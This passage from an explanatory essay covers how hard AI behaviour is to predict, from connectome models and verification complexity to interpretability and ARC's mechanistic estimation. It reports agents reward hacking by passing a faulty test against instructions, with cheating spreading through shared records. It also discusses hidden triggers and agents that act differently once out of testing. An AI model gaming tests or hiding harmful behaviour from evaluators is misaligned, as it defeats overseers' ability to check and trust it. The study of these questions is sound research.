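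The artificial unit with weights of 2 and −1 gave 2 for inputs of 3 and 4. If it also adds a constant of −3, the sum is −1 and the unit is silent. The file for an artificial network contains this constant, but a connectome contains nothing equivalent.

### What researchers add to the wiring

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much recorded activity is needed to predict a network when its wiring is known but the constants and other properties of its individual neurons are not. They used a simulated network, the teacher, as a stand-in for a brain. They gave a second network, the student, the teacher's connections but not those properties, and then adjusted the student until it reproduced the activity of a small sample of the teacher's neurons. The student could then predict the activity of the neurons outside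 the sample well above chance. A student without the teacher's connections could not. The number of neurons they had to record depended on how many independent patterns made up the network's activity, rather than on the network's size itself. Two of their teachers had the wiring of real fly circuits, one for movement in the larva and one for the adult's sense of direction.

Recordings have also made the worm's connectome more useful. The model in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* has connections only where the worm has synapses, but their strengths are fitted to recordings of worms whose neurons researchers stimulated one at a time. In worms left out of the fitting, its predictions matched the measured responses 92 per cent as well as repeated measurements matched each other. Models with shuffled wiring did much worse, so the connectome does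 help to predict responses once somebody has measured the strengths. Adding connections outside the connectome did not improve the predictions, which is surprising if peptides matter as much as Randi and colleagues think. Perhaps the fitted strengths of the wired connections already include some of the peptides' effect.

The worms of Randi and colleagues could not move during the recordings, so predicting their neural activity falls short of predicting a worm's behaviour. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) combines the connectome with whole-brain imaging and electrical measurements from cells to model how worms switch between crawling forward and backward. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) presents a model that predicts a worm's movements from recordings of its neurons. That study could not model the whole nervous system because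 each experiment records only some of the neurons.

Research on the fruit fly suggests that we can sometimes predict more from wiring alone. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, still had to add a task. They took the connections from the fly's visual system, trained the remaining parameters to perform the task, and could then predict how particular neurons respond. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, did no training. They simulated 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one fly, gave them all the same standard electrical properties, and connected them to a simulated body. The simulated fly walked around obstacles to 95 per cent of the odour sources in nine arenas. When they shuffled the connections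 but kept the number and sign of each neuron's connections, it reached only 18 per cent.

Some of the simulation's success comes from a rule that Minnick and colleagues wrote by hand. The rule sets the direction of each turn from the difference in odour between the fly's left and right sides, while the network determines whether and how strongly the odour attracts the fly. The simulation also went wrong where the connectome lacks information. In a living fly, any one odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, which help the fly learn about odours. In the simulation, it activated about 68 per cent, mainly because the model treats one class of connections as much more strongly excitatory than it is in the animal. The neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump also failed to drive its motor neuron, because the connectome does not record the electrical connection between them.

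Minnick and colleagues also tested the role of inputs. They recorded the commands that the network sent to the legs, turned the fly's starting direction by 30 degrees, and replayed the commands without sensory input. The fly reached 2 per cent of the odour sources. With its senses working, it reached 94 per cent from the same rotated start. The network succeeded by responding to what the fly sensed on the way, so a complete record of the commands from a successful run was almost useless from a slightly different start.

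### Errors that double

Even a predictor who has f and all the inputs needs the present state, and can usually measure a physical state only approximately. The billiard table with an obstacle has this difficulty, and a rule that anyone can work out by hand shows how fast the error can grow. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it at every step, and drop the whole part of the result. Starting from 0.3, the sequence goes 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8. If the starting value is wrong by a small amount ε, the error after n steps is

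2ⁿ × ε,

until it is as large as the whole range of possible values. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ reaches size 1 after about 33 steps, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. An instrument that is a thousand times more precise starts with an error of 10⁻¹³ and reaches the same point after about 43 steps. The thousandfold improvement buys only ten more steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

A predictor can still make some forecasts without measuring anything. For almost any starting value, the sequence spends about half of its time below 0.5 in the long run. Dorst notes that errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems and more slowly in others, although even an error that grows by the same small amount at each step will eventually ruin a forecast. Ismael adds in a footnote to *The Open Universe* that knowing microscopic details rarely helps people predict everyday events, because too many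 other factors disturb those details.

Sensitivity to small errors matters less for a digital system, because its state is a finite string of zeros and ones that anyone with access can copy exactly, leaving no initial error to grow. If two copies of a neural network perform the same operations in the same order on the same input, they produce exactly the same output, however sensitive the network is. Prediction becomes difficult again when the input is not exactly the same, the order of operations changes, or chance plays a part in choosing the output.

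### Randomness in model outputs

The software that picks a language model's next token starts from a score for each candidate. It usually converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the leading one has a probability of 73 per cent at T = 1 and 88 per cent at T = 0.5. The closer T is to zero, the more certain the leading token becomes. Unless the temperature is zero, the software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. This random draw is a further input to the open-system formula:

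s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t), r(t)).

Someone with the weights can calculate every probability exactly and still be unable to say what the model will write. If the most likely token has a probability of 90 per cent at each of 100 steps, the chance that the software picks it every time is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. In practice the random numbers used to pick tokens often come from a deterministic program that starts from a number called a seed, which is not part of the network. A predictor who also knows the seed can reproduce the whole text.

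Even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the highest-scoring token, the output can vary because computers round their results, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. The processors that run large models do many additions in parallel, and the order can depend on how many other requests they are handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token is picked when two have almost equal scores. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so the two texts may have little in common from there on.

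### Agents in company

A learned agent is a system that chooses actions in a way it learned from training, rather than by rules a programmer wrote. Many current agents are language models that can use tools, keep notes and exchange messages, all of which bring in new inputs. An agent that searches the web reads pages that other people may edit tomorrow, and an agent that answers a company's email will act on messages that nobody has written yet. An agent's actions also change its later inputs, as when a thermostat senses the warmth of its own heater.

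Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how much other agents can change an agent's behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code written just to get past a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example with code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In the main experiments, every agent ran on the same OpenAI model with fixed weights. Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier work. Of those who saw a cheat there that the automatic check had accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4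 per cent of those whose record contained only honest work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and placed in each network one agent that always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest. Agents later in the experiment had both more cheating neighbours and more time to give up on an honest solution, so that comparison alone could mislead. But in other experiments Vaid planted the record and changed only one feature of it at a time, and what agents saw clearly changed what they did. The task also mattered, since none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

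Very small changes to the instructions could have a large effect. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had seen no other agent cheat. In teams with an empty record and without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. What an agent had seen earlier also mattered. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat during a first problem, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated. The weights were the same in both cases, and most of the effect depended on the text of the conversation.

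Models with other weights behaved differently in the same surroundings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. Predicting a model's behaviour therefore requires knowing both its weights and its surroundings. Vaid recommends that evaluators let models see the graded work of other agents, because testing an agent alone would miss this kind of cheating.

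Someone who had the weights, instructions and random seeds for all 256 agents, and could reproduce every rounding error, could treat the network as one closed system and rerun it exactly. A deployed agent, however, may deal with people and with agents that run on other companies' models. Its developers do not have a complete list of these people and agents, let alone the agents' weights.

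## When working out the behaviour takes too much computation

A deterministic system's mechanism, starting state and inputs together fix what it will do, but a predictor who knows all of them still has to work out the behaviour. For some questions about programs, no general method of doing this exists, and for others a method exists but could take far longer than the age of the universe.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

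In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The code of a program is a piece of text, so a program can take another program's code, or even its own, as input. A modern version of the proof uses this to derive a contradiction:

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes the code of any program p and any input x. H always finishes. It returns "stops" if p stops on x, and "runs forever" if p does not.
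2. Anyone who has H can write a program D, which takes the code of a program p and uses H to find out what p does when its input is its own code. If H returns "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H returns "runs forever", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own code. If H returns "stops" for this case, D loops forever. If H returns "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way.
4. This contradicts the assumption that H is always right, so no such program exists.

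The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. It shows that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program prints "fire" for at least one input. To find out whether p stops on x, somebody could write a new program that ignores its own input, runs p on x with p's output hidden, and then prints "fire". The new program prints "fire" exactly when p stops on x, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The theorem does not apply to facts about the code itself, such as its length.

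Both theorems rule out a single method that gives the right answer for every program. Programmers can still prove that a particular program stops, and they often do. The Collatz conjecture is about one three-line program, so Turing's theorem does not rule out settling it. A method can take any program as input if it may sometimes return "don't know", as many tools for checking software do.

The theorems also require unlimited memory. A machine with a total of n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states. If it is deterministic and receives no outside input, then within 2ⁿ steps it either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself forever. For 8 bits, 256 steps are enough to find out whether it stops. For 300 bits, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A time limit also makes the question answerable in principle, because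 anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many. Since every real computer has limited memory, the practical obstacle is the amount of computation.

Neural networks show the same change from impossible to possible but slow. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in a version that reads a text and either accepts or rejects it. They asked whether there is any text that a given network accepts. No method can answer this for every idealised network that calculates with unlimited precision. If the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, a method exists, but the time any correct method needs on the hardest networks grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size.

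### A program with a hidden trigger

SHA-256 is a public procedure that turns any file into a string of 256 bits, called its hash. It cuts the file into blocks and mixes the bits of each block in 64 rounds of simple operations. Choose a string h, such as 256 zeros, and define a program by

f(x) = 1 if and only if SHA-256(x) = h,

with f(x) = 0 for every other input. The code is short and anybody can read it. A laptop can compute f for a short text in a few millionths of a second. Yet nobody can name an input for which f returns 1. Cryptographers know no method much better than trying one input after another, which would take about 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁷⁷, attempts. A machine that made a billion billion attempts a second would need more than 10⁴¹ times the age of the universe. Such an input almost certainly exists, because there are vastly more files than hashes, but nobody has proved that it does.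 Nor has anybody proved that there is no shortcut.

It is therefore easy to predict f's output for any single input, and a person who always predicts 0 will in practice never be wrong. But the claim that f never returns 1 is almost certainly false, even though it agrees with every test anyone is likely to run. Reading the code is more informative than testing. If the program deleted a user's files whenever f returned 1, testing would not reveal the problem, but someone reading the code would see the dangerous line and could remove it without finding the input that triggers it.

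People who know the same mechanism can still differ in what they can predict. If someone picks a secret text and uses its hash as h, that person knows an input that gives 1, while others who have the same code do not know one.

Testers of language models face a similar problem, because they cannot try every prompt. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a checker with access only to outputs may have to try them all before it can guarantee anything. With access to the weights, it might do better by reasoning about whole ranges of inputs at once.

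### How hard it is to verify a network

Verifying a network means proving that it has some property for every input in a given range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that this is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero and leave other sums unchanged. In the paper's version of the problem, the task is to decide whether some input that satisfies one set of linear conditions gives an output that satisfies another set. For example, an engineer might ask whether any position of a distant aircraft makes the network recommend a sharp turn.

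P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check that fast. The question about networks is in NP because the evidence is an input, which anyone can check by running the network. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP.

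To prove this for ReLU networks, Katz and colleagues turned logical puzzles into networks. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, each condition has three parts, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", and the task is to satisfy all the conditions together. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit can test this condition:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

If a and b are 0 and c is 1, the inner sum is 0 and so is y. If at least one part of the condition holds, the sum is at least 1 and y is exactly 1. The network adds up the results for all n conditions, so its output reaches n only if the puzzle has a solution. (Some extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A fast way to check whether any input makes the output reach n would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

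As of December 2026, nobody had proved whether P equals NP. If they differ, as most computer scientists believe, no method can verify every ReLU network quickly. If they are equal, a method exists whose running time grows only as a power of the network's size, though it might still be too slow to use. Either way, the result concerns the worst case. ReLU units can imitate logic gates, so somebody could build a ReLU network that does what the hash program does on inputs of a fixed length. Verifying that this network never returns 1 would be as hard as searching for the trigger. But training does not normally produce networks designed to hide something, and many trained networks are much easier to verify.

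Katz and colleagues demonstrated this with 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 ReLU units. A unit is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise, so a naive search would consider up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Their program could ignore most of the units, and it proved several properties, including that the networks never output an all-clear when another aircraft is sufficiently close and on a collision course.

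Most verifiers now calculate limits on what each layer can output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows why this can fail with a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1. One unit computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁ − x₂, and a third adds the two results to get 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The first two outputs also lie between −2 and 2, so a verifier that treats them as independent concludes only that the third lies between −4 and 4. It therefore cannot confirm that the third output stays below 3.

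A method like this is sound, because it never confirms a false property, but incomplete, because it sometimes returns "unknown". Better methods track how each quantity depends on the inputs. Complete verifiers also split the problem into cases, such as a particular unit being on or off, and the number of cases can double with every unit. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) says that researchers usually settle for sound but incomplete methods for large networks.

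In the 2026 round of the annual competition for these programs, the winner settled 3,164 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The problems included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of the questions about it allowed only a single pixel to change. There were also image-reading transformers, but their designers had cut them down to two or three layers to make them easier to verify.

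The benchmark's designers also ran the winning program on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, each asking whether slight changes to the pixels of one picture could change its label. The program failed to settle 2,994 of them (5 per cent) within the limit of 1,000 seconds per question, and 14 per cent for one network. These conditions were favourable, because the developers had trained the classifiers to be provably robust. That training reduces accuracy, and the two classifiers that had to withstand the largest changes labelled only about 57 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly.

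Results for language models are narrower still. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether findings about single inputs to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, hold for all sufficiently similar activations. Within one small radius of the original activations, its method could guarantee 85 per cent of 480 findings about the first layer. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check explanations of circuits. At the scale of GPT-2, it verified only how a model closes quotation marks, for a declared set of prompts and after the researchers had modified the model for the purpose. They found a counterexample outside that set. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding on real hardware could give a different result. Nobody has come close to verifying a claim such as "this model never inserts a security flaw", which would also require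 a mathematical definition of a security flaw.

### Computational irreducibility

In the hash example, each run of the program is quick, and the difficulty is the number of inputs. If a single run is long, a predictor needs a shortcut through its steps. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if there is no drastically more efficient way to find its outcome than running it.

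Wolfram's main examples were cellular automata. The simplest consist of a row of black and white cells. At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 of these elementary rules, numbered 0 to 255. Under rule 128, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. A black stretch therefore loses one cell at each end at every step, and anyone can predict that a stretch of 1,000 cells will vanish after 500 steps. Other rules produce patterns that look random, and Wolfram conjectured from computer experiments that most of these rules are irreducible.

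Proofs of irreducibility are much rarer. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so the halting problem applies to it, and no method can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. But that does not prove that finding its state after a million steps takes at least roughly a million steps of work. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld call Wolfram's definition somewhat loose, because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine. For lack of a better choice, they treat "irreducible" and "undecidable" as the same.

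Their reply to Wolfram is that scientists seldom want every detail. Nobody who forecasts the pressure of a gas needs the position of each molecule. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for simpler descriptions of all 256 elementary rules. They grouped the cells into blocks of N and replaced every block with one new cell, using a fixed translation P. The attempt succeeds if some new rule B satisfies

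P(Aᴺ(x)) = B(P(x))

for every row x, where Aᴺ means N steps of the original rule. In other words, running the original and then zooming out must give the same picture as zooming out first and running the new rule for one step.

Rule 146 looks random, but it simplifies to rule 128 if its cells are grouped into blocks of three and each block is counted as black only when all three of its cells are black. This works because, under rule 146, three black cells in a row can only come from five black cells in a row. Long black stretches therefore shrink steadily, even while everything around them looks chaotic. Someone who cannot predict the whole pattern can still predict that a black stretch of 3,000 cells will vanish after 1,500 steps.

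Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules and none for the other 16. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) searched among the elementary rules for coarse descriptions with blocks of up to seven cells. Blocks of seven have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible translations, and testing them all at a millisecond each would take about 10²⁸ years. Their program finished on a laptop because it abandoned a partial translation as soon as it led to a contradiction. They found no coarse description for the same 16 rules or for four others, and nobody knows whether the 16 have one at some larger scale.

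Many of the 240 systems were simple to begin with, and a coarse description can itself be complicated, so the result does not show that 240 irreducible systems are predictable. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, and its one simple coarse description records only that the pattern white, black, white, black, white never appears after the first row. Anyone can prove this by checking the 128 possible rows of seven cells that could come before the pattern. This is trivial as physics, but it is a general prediction about what the system will never do, even though no method can fully predict the system's long-run behaviour.

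They also describe a less trivial case, in which every cell has a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128, and neither affects the other. The combined system is irreducible because the letters are, yet the digits are easy to predict. Some questions about an irreducible system can therefore be easy to answer, but they may not be the ones people care about.

### Irreducibility as an argument against interpretability

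Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, applies the idea to AI. He thinks large neural networks resemble biological systems more than they resemble ordinary software. Some ecologists argue that ecosystems are irreducible because ecological communities are complex, organisms create new conditions for one another, and nobody can list in advance every feature of their surroundings that will matter. Park expects a highly capable AI agent in its environment to be irreducible too. If he is right, the most efficient way to predict what the agent will do is to run it in that exact environment, and studying its internals offers no shortcut.

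Park accepts that simple principles, such as those of game theory, can give coarse predictions, but he expects these to be narrow. Fisher's principle in biology, for example, explains why most sexually reproducing species have about as many male as female offspring, but almost nothing else about a species. He also says irreducibility caused the failure of the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from its neurons up.

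The comparison with biology is the weakest premise. Beren, a commenter who had worked in neuroscience, replied that researchers have full access to a network's internals and know its training data and training procedure, whereas neuroscientists can measure only a small part of a brain. Another commenter, Esben, thought that bad management could explain the failure of the Human Brain Project just as well. Park answered that better access speeds up research but does not make a system reducible. That is correct, but the Human Brain Project lacked such access, so its failure is poor evidence that the brain is irreducible.

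His claim that agents are irreducible is more plausible if it is about their exact actions. Even his critics accepted that nobody will predict everything a very capable agent does without running it. But the claim is still a conjecture, and not all of the ecologists' reasons support it. For example, if nobody can list the relevant features of an environment, the predictor lacks inputs that no amount of computation can supply. One critic also objected that calling systems reducible or irreducible treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no question.

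Even if an agent is irreducible, its internals may still offer a shortcut to some useful predictions. A commenter, Erik, gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Interpretability might likewise reveal that an agent checks whether it is still in a test environment and behaves differently depending on the result. Another commenter, Beth, objected that the argument from irreducibility would make people unpredictable too, although we predict them quite well from their goals and habits. Park agreed about people but replied that the hard part is finding such goals in a brain or in a network's internal data, where deceptive intent is probably a fine-grained trait spread over many interacting parts.

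This reply moves the argument away from irreducibility. Rule 110 shows that the mechanism of an irreducible system can yield a permanent prediction with little computation, so irreducibility alone cannot rule out a test for deception that also takes little computation. Whether trained networks allow such a test depends on how they represent their goals, which researchers have to find out by studying them. Park also doubted that the test would work in environments unlike those where researchers developed it. One critic answered that he was asking for a guarantee, which hardly any science can give. Nobody yet knows whether interpretability will resemble chemistry, whose models often work in new conditions, or ecology, whose models often do not.

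Running the agent is also a worse alternative than the argument suggests. A run predicts a single case, and even millions of runs would not reveal the trigger in the hash example. The run must also take place in the exact environment the prediction is about, which Park concedes researchers cannot always create. For example, they could not test an agent in a world where somebody has broken RSA, a widely used form of encryption, unless they could break it themselves. Erik added that some behaviour is too dangerous to discover by running the agent. If an agent behaves well until it has a real chance to do harm, researchers could learn its intentions only from a run in which it could do the harm they wanted to prevent.

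In the discussion, Park said he mainly doubted that interpretability would advance fast enough to make very capable AI safe. He may be right, but this is a forecast about a research field, and it would need evidence about how fast the field is advancing rather than a theorem about cellular automata.

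## When knowing the mechanism is cheaper than running it

Researchers have begun to test, in small neural networks, whether they can predict a system's behaviour from its internals with less computation than running it would take. A three-line program shows how this is possible.

```
def f(n):
    m = n**3 - n
    return m % 6
```

A program takes a whole number n and returns the remainder when n³ − n is divided by 6. Testing every n below 2⁶⁴ at a billion a second would take about 585 years and leave all larger numbers untested. But the result depends only on the remainder when n is divided by 6, which can be 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Six runs therefore cover every whole number, and all six return 0. Factoring n³ − n into (n − 1) × n × (n + 1) makes even those runs unnecessary, because three consecutive whole numbers always include a multiple of 3 and at least one even number.

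### A network that adds on a dial

Neel Nanda and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a trained network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network, a small transformer, learned to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so the answer for 100 and 20 is 7. It trained on 30 per cent of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right as well.

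This kind of addition works like a clock with 113 hours, on which 20 hours after 100 o'clock is 7 o'clock. The network had learned something close to this. Its first weights turn each number a into a position on a dial, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k sets how far the hand moves for each hour. Later layers combine the two numbers in line with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

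and a matching one for the sine. The last weights then give every candidate answer c a score close to

Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)),

where αₖ says how much dial k counts. The network used five dials, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The right answer gets the maximum of 1 on every dial, while a wrong answer may do well on some dials but not on all five.

Checking this formula doesn't require trying all 12,769 pairs, because the score depends only on how far c is from the right answer. If the five dials count equally, the right answer scores 5. Working through the 112 possible errors shows that no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6, so the formula is correct for every pair, including those outside the training data. However, the formula explains only about 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and a guarantee about the network itself has to account for the rest.

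Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that transformers of a slightly different design may instead add by averaging the two positions on the dial. If the positions are almost opposite each other, their average lies near the centre and that dial contributes little to the score. Two networks can therefore give the same answers but come closest to an error on different pairs, and someone who knows which algorithm a network uses can predict those pairs.

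These studies did not fully explain the middle of the network, where a block of ReLU units combines the two numbers. Researchers could describe what the block achieved, but they had to run it on every pair to confirm the description. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that in networks of the averaging type the units together approximate an integral, with each unit supplying one rectangle under a curve. They could then put an upper bound on the block's error using computation roughly proportional to its number of weights.

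All this took skilled people a long time. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automated the work for small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and update their activations after each. The method turned the networks for 32 of 62 simple tasks into short Python programs, which a reader can study in the same way as the three lines above.

### Shorter proofs and looser guarantees

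A guarantee about a trained network can also test an explanation of it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to find the largest number in a list and proved that each network gets at least a certain share of all lists right. There are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all of them is a valid proof and gives the exact accuracy, but it is the longest proof and requires no understanding of how the network works.

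A shorter proof uses the mechanism. These networks have a single layer, which gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can therefore group the lists, for example by their largest and next largest numbers, assume the least favourable values for everything else, and check each group in one step. The guaranteed accuracy is lower, because the least favourable values rarely occur together. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations of its workings gave tighter guarantees.

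*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers turn an explanation into a program that calculates a worst-case limit on the network's performance from its weights. They judge the explanation by how tight the limit is and how little computation it takes. A wrong explanation can make the limit loose or increase the computation needed, but it cannot make the limit false. This makes the test stricter than checking a few chosen inputs, which a wrong explanation may pass by luck.

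The method has trouble with whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation describes a table of weights as a simple pattern plus small leftovers with no visible pattern, and these leftovers add 1,000 amounts of 0.01 to a score, some positive and some negative. Most of them will cancel, and the total will typically be about 0.3. But a proof can't rely on this cancellation without a check of each amount, so its error bound has to be 10. The bound grows again when the result passes through another table with leftovers of its own. Gross and colleagues identified these compounding errors as a key obstacle, even though their networks had only one layer and no ReLU units. They suggested that future work might settle for what is typically true instead of what is true in the worst case.

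### Estimating a network's average from its weights

Someone who wants an estimate rather than a proof can assume that patternless errors mostly cancel. Gabriel Wu applied this approach to a network that finds the largest number in a list in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024). The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, has built a research programme on the same idea. ARC tries to calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights and compares the result with random sampling.

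Sampling means running the network on N random inputs and averaging the outputs. Its expected squared error is v/N, where v is the variance of the output, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. Sampling works for any network and requires no understanding of it, so it is a natural baseline. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that allows a "mechanistic" method to do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

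A mechanistic method derives its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose a network returns 1 for each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling estimates that the average over all inputs is 1, assuming those 100 are representative. A mechanistic method can count only the 100 inputs it has checked, unless the structure implies that the others also give 1.

ARC is mainly interested in rare catastrophes. A model might do something catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring each condition separately takes about three million samples in total, whereas observing a single catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

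So far ARC's clearest successes are with untrained networks that have random weights. If the incoming sum to a single ReLU unit follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, a formula gives the unit's average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while sampling needs some 340,000 runs to reach a typical error of 0.001. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to whole networks. In a wide network with random weights, each unit's incoming sum roughly follows a bell curve. The method estimates the network's average output without running it on any input. It passes means, variances and correlations from layer to layer, along with further statistics that record how the activations depart from a bell curve.

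Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proves that, for networks of a fixed depth whose units apply polynomial functions, mechanistic estimation can take less computation than sampling, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. In experiments on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers (layers between input and output) and about 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good with rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, it had a typical error under 30 per cent for events with a probability of around two in a million, which a sample of that size would almost always miss. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. On a real computer the method is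 often slower than sampling, according to the paper, because nobody has seriously tried to speed up the code.

Deep networks remain a problem for mechanistic methods. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited the public to find better methods, again for random networks. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allowed any approach, including sampling, within a fixed amount of computation. The networks in the first phase had 32 layers, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then switched to wider networks with 16 layers to give mechanistic methods a better chance.

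*A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey that a participant wrote with the help of a language model, cites other entrants' measurements of how such methods lose accuracy with depth. Each time the number of layers doubled, the error of one version of ARC's method grew by a larger factor, from about 3 to about 12. At 32 layers, a simpler method that assumes every sum follows an exact bell curve had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. But the weights were useful for deciding what to sample. One team did a quick calculation to sort units into almost always off, almost always on, and uncertain, then used its samples on the uncertain ones. According to the census, this gave the lowest raw error of any published entry.

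### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

Training makes the task harder because it creates dependencies between units that a method designed for random weights ignores. *AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC put the most effort into recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest. It compared its estimates of these networks' accuracy with estimates from sampling.

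| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 1 error in 13,000 | far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly as cheap as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that matches sampling |

In the smallest network, the output follows a simple linear formula in each of six regions of the input space. In four regions, the signs and sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, a pair of coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only in a sliver where the two numbers are almost the same. This sliver covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the inputs, or 1 in 13,000, which agrees closely with the measured error rate. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas estimating the error rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

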